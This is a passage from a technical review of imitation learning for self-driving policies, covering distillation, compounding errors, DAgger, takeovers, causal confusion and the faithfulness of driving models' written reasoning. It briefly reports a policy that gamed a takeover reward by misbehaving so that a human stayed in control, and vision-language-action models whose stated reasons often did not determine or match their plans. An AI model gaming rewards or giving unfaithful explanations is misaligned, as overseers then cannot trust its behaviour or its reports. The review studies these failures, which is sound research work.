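The boxes this teacher saw had no brake lights or hand signals, so it never learned to use these cues, which the student's cameras can see. It also had limited practice with pedestrians and cyclists, and its simulator only partly supported junctions with traffic lights. Its speed and acceleration were the least human-like part of its driving, which matters because other people need to predict what the car will do. The researchers suggest adding brake lights and hand signals through supervised training on real data, which would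 reintroduce human examples.

### Real recordings and larger teachers

Distillation can work without a simulator if people have labelled the recordings. *DistillDrive* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave the teacher the labelled positions, speeds and sizes of road users, along with the lane lines, and gave the student sensor data. The teacher assigned probabilities to many candidate paths, so the student could learn about alternatives to the one the human driver took. The losses matched the student's features to the teacher's at two stages of the network and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to match their probabilities.

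The full system halved the baseline's collision rate on recorded scenes and gained three points on NAVSIM. It also included reinforcement learning and a new way of modelling motion, so distillation may account for only part of the improvement.

A teacher built from recordings can still have information that the student lacks. Labellers, or a program that processes a recording afterwards, can mark the pedestrian's position in early frames by using later ones, in which she has stepped out from behind the van. If they do, the teacher will again react to someone the student can't see.

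A teacher's advantage can also be its size. Large vision-language-action models may be too slow to drive a car. According to *LEAD*, SimLingo needs more than a second per frame on a graphics card that runs the final *LEAD* student in 70 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres in one second and about one metre in 70 milliseconds. Distillation lets a developer run the large model during training and put only the small student in the car.

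Yang and colleagues describe several academic systems of this kind. VLM-AD has a large vision-language model write explanations and action labels for driving scenes, and trains a smaller driving network to predict them through extra outputs. Found-RL combines distillation from a large model with reinforcement learning to produce a fast policy. In most of the systems they survey, the teacher's signal keeps the student from losing skills while reward-based training improves it. CRAFT does this without a larger model, using a slowly updated copy of the student as the teacher.

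When a large teacher and a small student receive the same sensor data, a pedestrian behind a parked van is hidden from both. If the teacher has learned to slow for parked vans, the student can learn to do the same, because the van is visible in the image. The small network may still be unable to represent everything the large one does.

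## Drift away from the demonstrations and how recovery is taught

A student can copy its teacher almost perfectly on recorded scenes and still drive off the road, because its own small mistakes take it into situations that the recordings don't contain. The policy causes this distribution shift itself, but changes in the world can also cause distribution shift. If a car was trained only in sunshine, a snowstorm is outside its training data even if it has driven perfectly until then.

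Comparing the policy's camera images with those an expert would record on the same road distinguishes the two kinds of shift. If the expert's images would also be unlike the training data, the world has changed, as it did for the *LEAD* student in a simulated town left out of its training data. If only the policy's images are unlike it, the policy has caused the shift. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) measures this second kind as the policy's average error on its own drives minus its average error on the expert's.

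Recording in more towns and weather conditions helps a policy handle new environments, but it does little about drift if every expert stays in the middle of the lane. The two problems interact because a policy is more likely to make its first mistake in an unfamiliar place.

### How one mistake leads to many

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of a cloned policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a drive has T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. On the expert's drives, the policy departs from the expert's action with average probability ε. The argument then has three steps:

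1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in familiar situations. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the policy's error rate at that step on the expert's drives.
2. After the first mistake, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, and ε gives no information about how it behaves there. In the worst case, every remaining decision has a cost of 1, and there are at most T of them.
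3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Σₜ εₜ · T. The values of εₜ average ε, so they add up to Tε, and the total is T²ε.

Take a one-minute drive with ten decisions a second and an error rate of 0.001. The bound is 600² × 0.001 = 360 steps. The expected number is lower if mistakes are equally likely at every step, because the first one usually comes partway through the drive. If the car never recovers from it, the chance of being off course at step t is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, and the expected number of steps off course is

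Σₜ (1 − 0.999ᵗ) ≈ 149, for t from 1 to 600.

Nothing goes wrong in 55% of these drives, and in the other 45% the car spends an average of 33 seconds off course. On short drives, the time off course grows close to quadratically with the length of the drive, from an average of 1.8 steps in six seconds to 7.0 in twelve.

A car that can recover spends much less time off course. If each error lasts only one step, the car spends an average of 600 × 0.001 = 0.6 steps off course, or about 3 if recovery takes five steps. An open-loop test can't distinguish these cars from one that never recovers, because all of them match the expert on 99.9% of recorded decisions. Halving the error rate of the car that never recovers would reduce its average time off course from 149 steps to 82, so teaching it to recover helps far more.

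Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, put recovery into the bound:

extra cost ≤ u · T · ε.

The term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the drive if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs five steps to get back on course, u is about 5. If a mistake can do permanent damage, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. In this version, ε is the policy's error rate in situations that it reaches itself, which can't be measured from recordings of the expert.

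### Does a longer drive have to be worse?

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how many demonstrations a policy needs. They studied cloning with log loss, −log π(a | o), the same loss that mixture outputs use. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by no more than

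8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n.

R is the largest possible total reward for a drive, |Π| is the number of policies available in training, and n is the number of complete demonstrated drives. The formula doesn't include the number of steps.

The proof is based on whole drives rather than single decisions. The policy and the expert behave identically until their first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement during a drive is the same whichever of them is driving. Recordings of the expert are therefore enough to estimate this chance, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A drive with a disagreement can lose at most R.

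If a drive earns a point for every good step, R grows with the length of the drive, and the possible shortfall grows only in proportion. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, even a method that can question the expert during training can't improve on this in general.

These results require that training could, in principle, produce a policy identical to the expert, which is impossible when the teacher can see a pedestrian behind a van and the student can't. They also assume that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a single driving network does. When the expert's actions vary randomly, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the drive's length.

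Steering causes a further problem because it is continuous. If the expert steers 0.1 and the network outputs 0.1001, the two have technically disagreed. A network that outputs a single number will disagree at almost every step, so a guarantee based on exact agreement is useless. What matters then is whether small errors shrink or grow. Suppose the car's sideways error e follows

eₜ₊₁ = g · eₜ + 1 mm,

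where the extra millimetre is a fresh copying error at each step, and g depends on both the car's dynamics and how the policy steers when the car is off-centre. After 60 steps, or six seconds, the error is just under 1 centimetre if g is 0.9, 6 centimetres if g is 1, and about 3 metres if g is 1.1. An expert who stays near the centre of the lane gives very little evidence about the steering response that determines g. A policy can therefore match the recorded steering very closely and still have a g above 1.

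Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that would settle down by themselves. They constructed pairs of systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations, but the corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other. A smooth policy, with at most a fixed kind of random noise, must then fail in this way in one of them. If the system is unstable without control, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

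| Setting | Main assumptions | How extra cost can grow with the number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery | Known error rate on the expert's drives; anything may happen after a mistake | With the square |
| Recovery | Known error rate on the policy's own drives; one mistake adds at most u | In proportion |
| Log loss | Training can select the expert's exact policy; the expert is consistent; steps share parameters | Not at all if total reward has a fixed limit; otherwise in proportion |
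| Continuous actions | Expert recordings only; unknown dynamics; smooth policy with simple noise | Exponentially in the worst case |

Despite the exponential result, Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that plain cloning can work if the expert's data are spread widely enough around the usual path. More complex policies can help too. In a simulation of one of their difficult systems, a diffusion policy drifted less than squared-error cloning, and it drifted even less when it carried out four or eight actions in a row before taking a new observation. Sending no control signal eventually beat every learned policy because this system was stable by itself.

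Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that carrying out actions in chunks prevents errors from growing exponentially in stable systems. The policy must complete each chunk without reacting to new observations, so the result doesn't apply to one that predicts a five-second path but replans every tenth of a second. This requirement is awkward for driving, because a car carrying out a chunk of eight actions at ten per second would travel 11 metres at 50 km/h without responding to anything new.

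### Editing the demonstrations

The easiest way to teach recovery is to alter existing recordings so that the car appears to have drifted, and to add a path back. ALVINN and DAVE-2 did this with shifted camera views. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from Waymo, did it for a policy that received a top-down drawing of the road and its traffic. The training data contained about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving.

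ChauffeurNet taught its policy to recover by altering recorded paths. It moved a path's midpoint by up to half a metre in either direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the new point that rejoined the original path. It discarded curves that were too sharp to drive. It gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the policy wouldn't learn to wander.

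Some altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. The researchers kept these on purpose because they had added penalties for predicted positions that overlapped another road user or lay off the road, and human recordings contained no collisions for the penalties to act on. They also kept the policy from copying the bad paths by switching off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, which left only the penalties and some extra prediction tasks.

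Every version handled simple lane following, stop signs and red lights in simulation. The versions differed in harder tests, each with 20 variations. In one, the car started away from the lane centre as it approached a bend. In another, a parked car partly blocked its way.

| Training | Recovered at the bend | Hit the parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0% | About half |
| Altered paths added | 50% | About half |
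| Altered paths and penalties | 50% | About half |
| Altered paths, penalties, imitation loss at half weight | 100% | About half |
| Altered paths, penalties, imitation loss off for half the examples | 100% | 10% |

Training on altered paths alone taught the car to recover only at lower speeds, and didn't teach it to pass an obstacle. The last version was the best overall, but it sometimes tried to pass a slow car too aggressively and touched the edge of the road. It drove much better than plain imitation, but predicted recorded human paths less accurately. It also drove a real car, though Bansal and colleagues judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

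This method needs an input that a program can edit realistically. A program can easily move a box on a drawing, but a camera image from half a metre to the left has to show things that the original camera may not have seen. The program also generates the recovery, which always returns to the recorded path, even if a real driver would have stopped or stayed in the next lane. The other road users don't respond to the change.

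A related method, *CCIL* by Guo, Jing and colleagues, changes the policy's input without inventing recovery examples. It removes the car's own state from the input, leaving only the car's surroundings. It also shifts the origin of the coordinate system by a random amount, because coordinates centred exactly on the car would reveal some of the same information. The paper reports significantly better results than earlier methods on two large sets of real recordings.

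### Disturbing the expert

A developer can record real recoveries by pushing the car off course while the expert drives. In an example from Tampuu and colleagues, software adds a rightward drift to the driver's steering signal. The driver steers sharply left, and the car returns to its lane. The policy trains on the driver's own signal, without the added drift, so it learns the correction but not the drift.

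The disturbances should resemble the errors that the finished policy will make, but nobody knows what those are before training. DART, the method that Laskey and colleagues introduced, solves this by alternating between recording and training. After each round it compares the latest policy with the expert. For a single control such as steering, it estimates the variance of the noise as

σ² = average of (policy's action − expert's action)².

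It then rescales the noise to match a guess at the final policy's total error and records more demonstrations. If the policy's steering is usually off by about two degrees, the expert faces disturbances of roughly that size.

Laskey and colleagues tested DART on robot walking and grasping, but not on driving. On simulated walking robots, it did about as well as DAgger, a method that lets the learner control the robot during training. On a simulated humanoid, DART needed as little as a third of DAgger's computing time. DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less than the expert. Four people also used DART to teach a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, and the robot performed 62% better on average than with plain cloning.

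According to Zhang and colleagues, the noise doesn't have to adapt to the policy. They proved that a single round of random noise of a fixed size can prevent exponential error growth if the expert can stabilise the system and both the expert's policy and the dynamics are smooth. The recordings must include some undisturbed drives, because noise can shift the average path away from the expert's normal path. On a simulated humanoid, this method was more reliable than DART or DAgger.

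Tampuu and colleagues warn that such disturbances may be too dangerous outside a simulator. Small disturbances are safer but teach only small recoveries. At ten decisions a second, independent random pushes mostly cancel out before the car has moved far, which is probably why driving researchers often use noise that lasts for several steps. The analysis of DART assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert drives, but a person whose steering is repeatedly disturbed may well become more cautious.

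### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects corrections in the situations that the policy actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm works as follows:

1. Record the expert driving, and store the observations and actions in a dataset.
2. Train a policy on the whole dataset by behavioural cloning.
3. Let this policy drive, and record the observations it encounters.
4. Ask the expert which action it would have taken at each of them.
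5. Add these new pairs to the dataset and keep all the old ones.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N rounds.
7. Test the policies from all the rounds and keep the best one.

In step 3, the expert can make some of the decisions during early rounds, when the policy might otherwise get into situations that a better policy would never reach. In experiments, letting the policy drive alone after the first round often worked best.

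With enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

extra cost ≤ u · T · ε_N + a constant.

Here ε_N is the lowest average error any single available policy could achieve across the situations from all N rounds. In the one-minute example, with u = 5 and ε_N = 0.001, the first term is 3 steps. The number of rounds the guarantee requires grows roughly in proportion to u · T. The proof also assumes a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks don't have, so the guarantee is a useful guide for a modern driving policy but may not hold.

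Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, on a track floating in space. A person supplied the correct steering, and the policy was a linear function of the pixels in a small image. With plain cloning, extra laps of human driving didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, using one lap per round, the kart had stopped falling off by the end of 15 rounds.

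DAgger was also tested on policies trained to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so a cloned policy often got stuck when it ended up right next to one. DAgger added these situations to the training set, and the policy learned to get free.

These results don't contradict Foster and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that training can select the expert's exact policy. A linear function of a few hundred pixels almost certainly can't reproduce a person's steering. Driving networks are far more capable, but they often lack information that their expert has. DAgger has also helped them, for example in *Learning by Cheating*, where the teacher labelled the student's own driving.

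DAgger needs an expert who can give a good action for any situation, which Laskey and colleagues note is tedious and difficult for people. Drivers normally turn the wheel, see what the car does and adjust. A person labelling someone else's drive gets no feedback and has to guess how much steering would have been enough, so the labelled corrections may be too strong, too weak or late.

Peng, Mo and colleagues, in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, consider it unrealistic to ask a person to take part in training where control switches at random between them and the policy. A program can label millions of situations without tiring, which makes DAgger much more practical in a simulator. But a privileged program will still brake for pedestrians the student can't see. On a real road, DAgger also has to let the policy drive while it still makes the mistakes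 that training should remove.

### Learning from takeovers

A safety driver can let the policy drive and take over only when necessary. The recording then contains the situation the policy got into and a correction by someone in full control of the car. Companies that test cars with safety drivers collect such data anyway.

Several methods use only part of this information. According to Peng and colleagues, HG-DAgger discards everything recorded while the policy was driving. Intervention Weighted Regression doesn't teach the policy to avoid the actions that made the person intervene.

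Their own method, Proxy Value Propagation, learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. When a person intervenes, it records both the person's action and the one the policy wanted to take, and minimises

(Q(s, a_person) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_policy) + 1)².

When a person intervenes, training pushes the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the policy's action towards −1. It also moves the value of each recorded action towards slightly less than the best value available in the next situation, which spreads the information to moments when nobody intervened. The policy learns to choose actions with high values. In four simulated environments, including CARLA and the game Grand Theft Auto V, this method learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning and performed better.

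A simpler scheme, which gave a reward of +1 for every moment under human control, failed in a preliminary experiment. The policy learned to misbehave all the time because this kept the person in control and earned the most reward.

Takeovers are also hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the person was satisfied, and their method doesn't allow for reaction time. If a driver reacts one second late, ten bad decisions may not get a negative label. A nervous driver may intervene when the policy is about to do something sensible. Useful takeovers become rarer as the policy improves, so each one takes more hours of supervision to collect.

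The person monitoring the policy has to stay alert throughout. Participants told the researchers that random variation in the policy's actions made monitoring exhausting, so the researchers removed it. Drivers also can't safely demonstrate recovery from every dangerous situation, because a sensible driver intervenes before the worst ones develop. TakeAD, described in a survey by Yang and colleagues, uses takeovers differently, turning them into pairs of preferred and rejected behaviours.

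### Practising in a simulator

In a simulator, a policy can make dangerous mistakes without hurting anyone, and an expert program can correct all of them. The difficult part is producing what the sensors would have recorded. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of closed-loop training, notes that simulation has become much more complex now that policies act directly on sensor data, because the simulator has to render detailed images after every action.

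*OPTED* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which needs a huge number of attempts, to train a teacher that doesn't need rendered images. The camera policy starts from human demonstrations, then drives in the rendered simulator while the teacher labels the situations it reaches. This supervised learning typically needs orders of magnitude less interaction than reinforcement learning, so far fewer images have to be rendered.

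*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026), a study by Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the Technical University of Berlin, addresses three weaknesses of earlier DAgger systems for driving. In those systems, the expert offered too narrow a choice of paths and speeds, took over too early or too late, and relied on information that the student couldn't see. An early takeover leaves little to recover from, and a late one may make a crash unavoidable. The method uses short forward simulations of vehicle motion to decide when the expert should take over and what it should demonstrate.

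The researchers compared the result with SimLingo, the language-guided CARLA model.

| Test | SimLingo | RoG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2, driving score | 22 | 45 |
| Fail2Drive, success rate in situations unlike the training data | 55% | 63% |

On Bench2Drive's short routes, RoG-DAgger beat SimLingo by 5.0 points in driving score and 6.0 percentage points in success rate. The much larger gain on Longest6 v2 fits the theory, since an uncorrected mistake has more time to do damage on a long route. The Fail2Drive result suggests that practice in recovering can also help in unfamiliar surroundings.

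A policy can also reach such scores without training on its own driving. The six-camera *LEAD* student learned only from a fixed set of expert drives and came within two points of RoG-DAgger on Longest6 v2, and the version with more sensors did much better. These systems differ in too many ways to show which method is better, but a more suitable expert and better sensors can evidently prevent many mistakes that a policy would otherwise have to recover from.

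*Lao Siji* (2026) uses neural reconstructions of real streets instead of CARLA's artificial ones. A network learns to render each recorded street from new viewpoints. The method adapts openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in five rounds. The first uses 1,031 reconstructed scenes and the other four use 719 scenes from a different dataset, none of which appear in the test. After each round, the method adds the newly visited situations to the collection and retrains from openpilot's original weights.

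No expert labels these situations. For some of them, a program constructs a corrected path from the centre line of the route. If the car is lagging with nothing to yield to, the program also raises the target speed to that of the human driver or nearby traffic, because the original model's plans gradually slowed to a stop when it drove in closed loop. Other situations have no target path, so the policy learns from penalties on its plan, such as one for passing too close to something. The benchmark penalises slow driving, so the speed correction could improve the score without making the car better at judging when to go.

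Reconstructions are most reliable near the recording car's path. Farther away, the renderer has to fill in surfaces that no camera captured. *Lao Siji* keeps only situations from before the car's first infraction, and in the first set of scenes they must also be within 4 metres of the recorded path. This probably avoids many bad images, but it also excludes large deviations. Poor rendering can also teach a policy the wrong cues, as the distortions in PilotNet's shifted images did.

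Another option is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after the car takes a given action, either as video or as internal features. World models don't need a hand-built simulated town, but they learn largely from recordings of competent driving, so their predictions are likely to be weakest just after a serious mistake, when a policy most needs accurate practice.

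## Policies that learn a correlate instead of the cause

Besides drifting, a policy that matches its expert on recordings can fail on the road because it has learned to rely on the wrong signal. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate this in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* with two imagined policies that learn from the same drives. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings, but only the policy without the dashboard drives well, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

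Suppose the camera takes ten images a second and the expert brakes for three seconds because of a pedestrian. The brake indicator light is off in the first of those 30 images and on in the other 29. The rule "brake if the light is on" therefore makes only two mistakes, one when the expert starts braking and one when she stops. When the policy drives, however, it brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only if it brakes, so it never slows for the pedestrian.

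This problem is called causal confusion. In ordinary supervised learning, a misleading correlate often does no harm because the test data contain the same correlation, but a driving policy's own actions can break it. In the recordings, p(brake | light on) is close to 1. The relevant probability on the road is p(brake | do(light on)), the chance that the expert would brake if somebody switched the light on by hand. Since the light has no effect on her, this is her usual rate of braking.

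### More information, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They gave one policy the usual observation and another the same observation plus the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a number in a corner of the screen. Both policies predicted held-out recordings almost perfectly. But the policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did, and in Pong they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

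They also cite an earlier driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't, but when it drove, it averaged 6.5 collisions compared with the other policy's 3.4 and needed more than twice as many interventions.

Their remedy is to find out which parts of the observation the expert responds to. If an observation has n separate factors, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. A mask G, a list of ones and zeros, represents each set, and one network learns to act under all of them:

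π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G),

where x ⊙ G sets the masked factors to zero. Training draws a new mask at random each time. The researchers then search for the best mask in one of two ways:

- They ask the expert what to do in the situations where policies with different masks disagree most.
- They let policies with different masks act, record each one's total reward, and estimate by linear regression how much each factor helps.

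With 30 factors there are about a billion masks, but the regression needs only one weight per factor. On the two control tasks, the reward-based search found the true causes within tens of attempts. The search also worked on Pong and one other game, where asking the expert did not help.

The method needs observations that are already separated into meaningful factors, and camera images are not. Testing masks also means letting bad policies act, as DAgger does. De Haan and colleagues tested the method only on simple tasks and left realistic driving to future work.

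### The NoCrash study

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports causal confusion in simulated driving even though no misleading signal was deliberately added. Its benchmark, NoCrash, has 25 trips in an early version of CARLA, with no traffic, regular traffic or dense traffic. A trip fails if the car has a significant collision or runs out of time.

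Their policy, CILRS, extends the branched network for following commands. It uses a larger image network, pretrained to classify photographs, and adds an output that predicts the car's speed. It learned from 10 hours of driving by a privileged program in one town. The table gives the percentage of trips completed with and without speed prediction.

| Traffic | Training town, without speed prediction | Training town, CILRS | New town and weather, without speed prediction | New town and weather, CILRS |
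|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

CILRS was a clear advance in 2019. It completed 97% of trips in the empty training town, compared with 79% for the original branched network, and 24% in dense traffic in the new town and weather, compared with 2%. But a trip could count as completed even if the agent ran red lights, and CILRS crossed 47% of traffic lights on red even in the empty training town.

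More data often made CILRS worse. In the new town with new weather and no traffic, its success rate fell from 91% with 10 hours of training data to 55% with 100 hours. The whole decline came from trips that ran out of time, which rose from 4% to 42%. With regular traffic there, success fell from 57% to 43%. In the training town, the extra data did little harm, and it helped slightly in regular traffic. All 100 hours came from that one town, so the result is a warning about repetitive data, not about large datasets in general. Networks that weren't pretrained on photographs did best with 100 hours, but still worse than the best pretrained networks.

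Results also depended heavily on the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS 12 times with different seeds and report that success could change by up to 42% on tasks with traffic. Pretraining on photographs reduced their measure of variation from 23% to 4% in the empty town, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. Of two networks that differed only in their seeds, one often hit other vehicles and the other tended to stop when there was no danger. A comparison based on one training run per method could therefore easily rank the worse method higher.

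### Why stopped cars stayed stopped

Many of the trips that ran out of time ended with the car standing still for no reason. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. It develops as follows:

1. The expert waits at a red light for, say, 30 seconds. At ten recordings a second, this gives 300 examples in which the speed is zero and the expert doesn't accelerate, and perhaps one in which the speed is zero and she does.
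2. The policy receives the car's speed as an input. The rule "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" is right in 300 of the 301 examples.
3. Recognising a green light in an image is much harder to learn than reading one number, and it would correct only one example.
4. When the policy drives, it stops, perhaps for a good reason. Its speed is now zero, so it doesn't accelerate, and its speed stays at zero. The light turning green changes only the image, which has little influence on the pedals.

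The share of trips that failed this way grew with the amount of training data. Longer recordings contain more waiting, and in a single town they add little variety to offset it.

The extra output in CILRS reduces the problem by making the network predict the car's speed from image features alone. The part that drives uses the same features, so training favours those that indicate how fast a car should be going, such as free space ahead, a bend or the colour of a traffic light. The policy then depends less on the speed input. In the empty new town, this change alone raised success from 66% to 90%. The shortcut remains because the driving part still receives the speed directly, and some cars still got stuck.

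### Repeating the previous action

The inertia problem is a special case of a policy learning to repeat the expert's previous action. Giving the policy several past images helps it judge how fast other cars are moving, which a single image doesn't show, but those images also reveal what the expert was just doing, and she usually keeps doing it. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They argue that it arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out her previous action from what it sees.

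They tested this by training a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone. On six simulated robots, a cloned policy's actions were always easier to predict than the expert's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the squared prediction error was eight times smaller for the cloned policy than for the expert. The more predictable a policy's actions were compared with the expert's, the worse it tended to perform.

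*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough condition for when training will favour copying. Suppose the expert changes her action in 1% of moments, and a policy that repeats her last action has an error of 1 at those moments and 0 at all others. Its average error is 0.01, so training will favour it over a policy that drives well but has an average error of 0.02.

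Their remedy gives more weight to the moments when the expert's action changes. They first train a small network ψ to predict each action from earlier actions alone, and measure its error:

error_t = (ψ(a_{t−1}, a_{t−2}, …) − a_t)².

They then increase the weight wₜ in the cloning loss for the moments with the largest errors. For a car at a red light, those include the moment when the light turns green. The extra step takes less than 15 minutes. The table shows the percentage of trips completed in NoCrash's dense traffic.

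| Policy | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 |
| Current and past images | 33.0 | 25.7 |
| Past images randomly hidden in training | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| DAgger, with 120,000 expert labels | 35.2 | 28.3 |
| Extra weight on changes of action | 43.4 | 36.8 |

The new weights added about ten percentage points for policies that saw past images. When such a policy also received its speed, this gain only let it match the policy that saw a single image, so past images brought no net benefit. Past images did help when the researchers withheld the speed. Removing a risky input is a poor remedy by itself, since the single-image policy was nearly useless without its speed (first row).

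Randomly hiding past images hardly helped. ChauffeurNet had used a similar method, hiding the car's past positions in half of its training examples (*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, 2025). The weighting method gives mislabelled actions extra weight because they look like sudden changes. With very large weights, the car sometimes failed even to stay in its lane.

Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion is the right diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites a dissenting view that the problem is distribution shift caused by feedback from the policy's own actions. The two accounts overlap, because a shortcut does no damage until the policy's actions break the correlation it relies on. But they suggest different remedies: finding the true causes for causal confusion, and collecting data from the policy's own driving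 for distribution shift. The same paper observes that each known case has so far needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another case.

### Shortcuts in a 2025 planner

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) looked for shortcuts in PlanT 2.0, a policy trained to imitate PDM-Lite, the rule-based CARLA expert. PlanT 2.0 receives a list of nearby objects and a simple road map, so the researchers could move or delete one object and see how the plan changed. The policy scored 74.7 on the long routes of Longest6 v2, slightly above PDM-Lite's 73, but these edits revealed several faults.

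The policy's response to roadworks depended on the traffic cones. When the researchers deleted the cones and left the warning sign in the lane, the policy planned to drive straight into the sign. When they moved the whole obstacle to the opposite lane, the policy swerved as if the obstacle were still in its own lane.

Another fault closely resembles the brake-light example. The expert, PDM-Lite, passes an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in its recordings the road is always clear when the car is at an angle. Researchers rotated the car while oncoming traffic blocked the way, and at about 10 to 15 degrees the policy's planned speed jumped to that of normal driving in all four scenarios tested. The policy treated the angle as a cue to go, although the angle results from the expert's decision to go.

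PlanT 2.0 also learned to anticipate CARLA's scripted events. In one scenario a parked car pulls out, and the policy brakes before that car moves, apparently in response to the arrangement of parked cars. The simulator times the manoeuvre by the speed of the policy's car, so braking early delays it. The policy's car then reaches a position that never occurred in training, with the other car still parked, and accelerates into a collision.

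The researchers left the car's speed out of the input because including it led to causal confusion in early trials. The policy seems to have used the speed limit as a substitute. When a pedestrian was crossing ahead, raising the limit from 50 to 120 km/h moved the planned stopping point closer to the pedestrian, as if the car were already travelling faster.

Some of these faults may be specific to CARLA, where obstacles and events vary little, and to an expert that always makes the same manoeuvre. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied scenarios and demonstrations, but did not test whether this would remove the shortcuts.

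### Stated reasons and actual plans

A vision-language-action model can write a reason, such as slowing for a pedestrian, before it plans a path. If the reason determined the path, a developer could read the reason to check for shortcuts. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) warns that better driving scores don't show that the reason determines the path, since they could come from new shortcuts in the language.

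In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons written by four models, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and had each model plan again from the same images. Any change of wording might disturb a model, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning, then compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras.

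For Alpamayo-1.5, a successor to *Alpamayo-R1*, changing the meaning of the text moved the path 14–19% as much as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and another model, ORION, the average was about 3%, and deleting the text or replacing it with filler had a much larger effect than changing its meaning. These percentages need careful interpretation, because reversing a small nudge should move the path much less than blanking the cameras.

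The researchers also checked whether each model's original path went the way its text said.

| Model | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 scenes |

Both Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The test may underrate them, since a car that moves slightly left on a right-hand bend can still end up further right. AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, even though changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. The two probably agree because both depend on the same inputs, such as the driving instruction. An explanation can therefore accurately describe what a car will do without causing it.

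When the researchers erased from the images the object that a model had named, the model's new text no longer mentioned it. The text therefore responds to the scene, but the model's new path didn't always follow the manoeuvre that the new text described.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The models' accuracy on these questions barely correlated with the error of their planned paths (r = −0.1), although 13 models are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene, and its path didn't change. The effects Manalu and colleagues measured across 349 driving events suggest this scene wasn't typical.

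Training a model to reason first and plan afterwards doesn't necessarily make its plans depend on its reasoning. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a planner trained on the model's own written reasoning still got drastically worse without its "textual priors" (background information supplied as text).

### Changing one cue at a time

A developer can test for a shortcut by changing the suspected cue, holding everything else fixed and seeing whether the action changes. For the brake light, the test would go like this:

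1. Take images with no pedestrian and the brake light off, and edit a copy of each so that the light is on.
2. Make a second copy with a change of similar size that shouldn't matter, such as switching on a different dashboard lamp.
3. Run the policy on all three versions with the same random seed.
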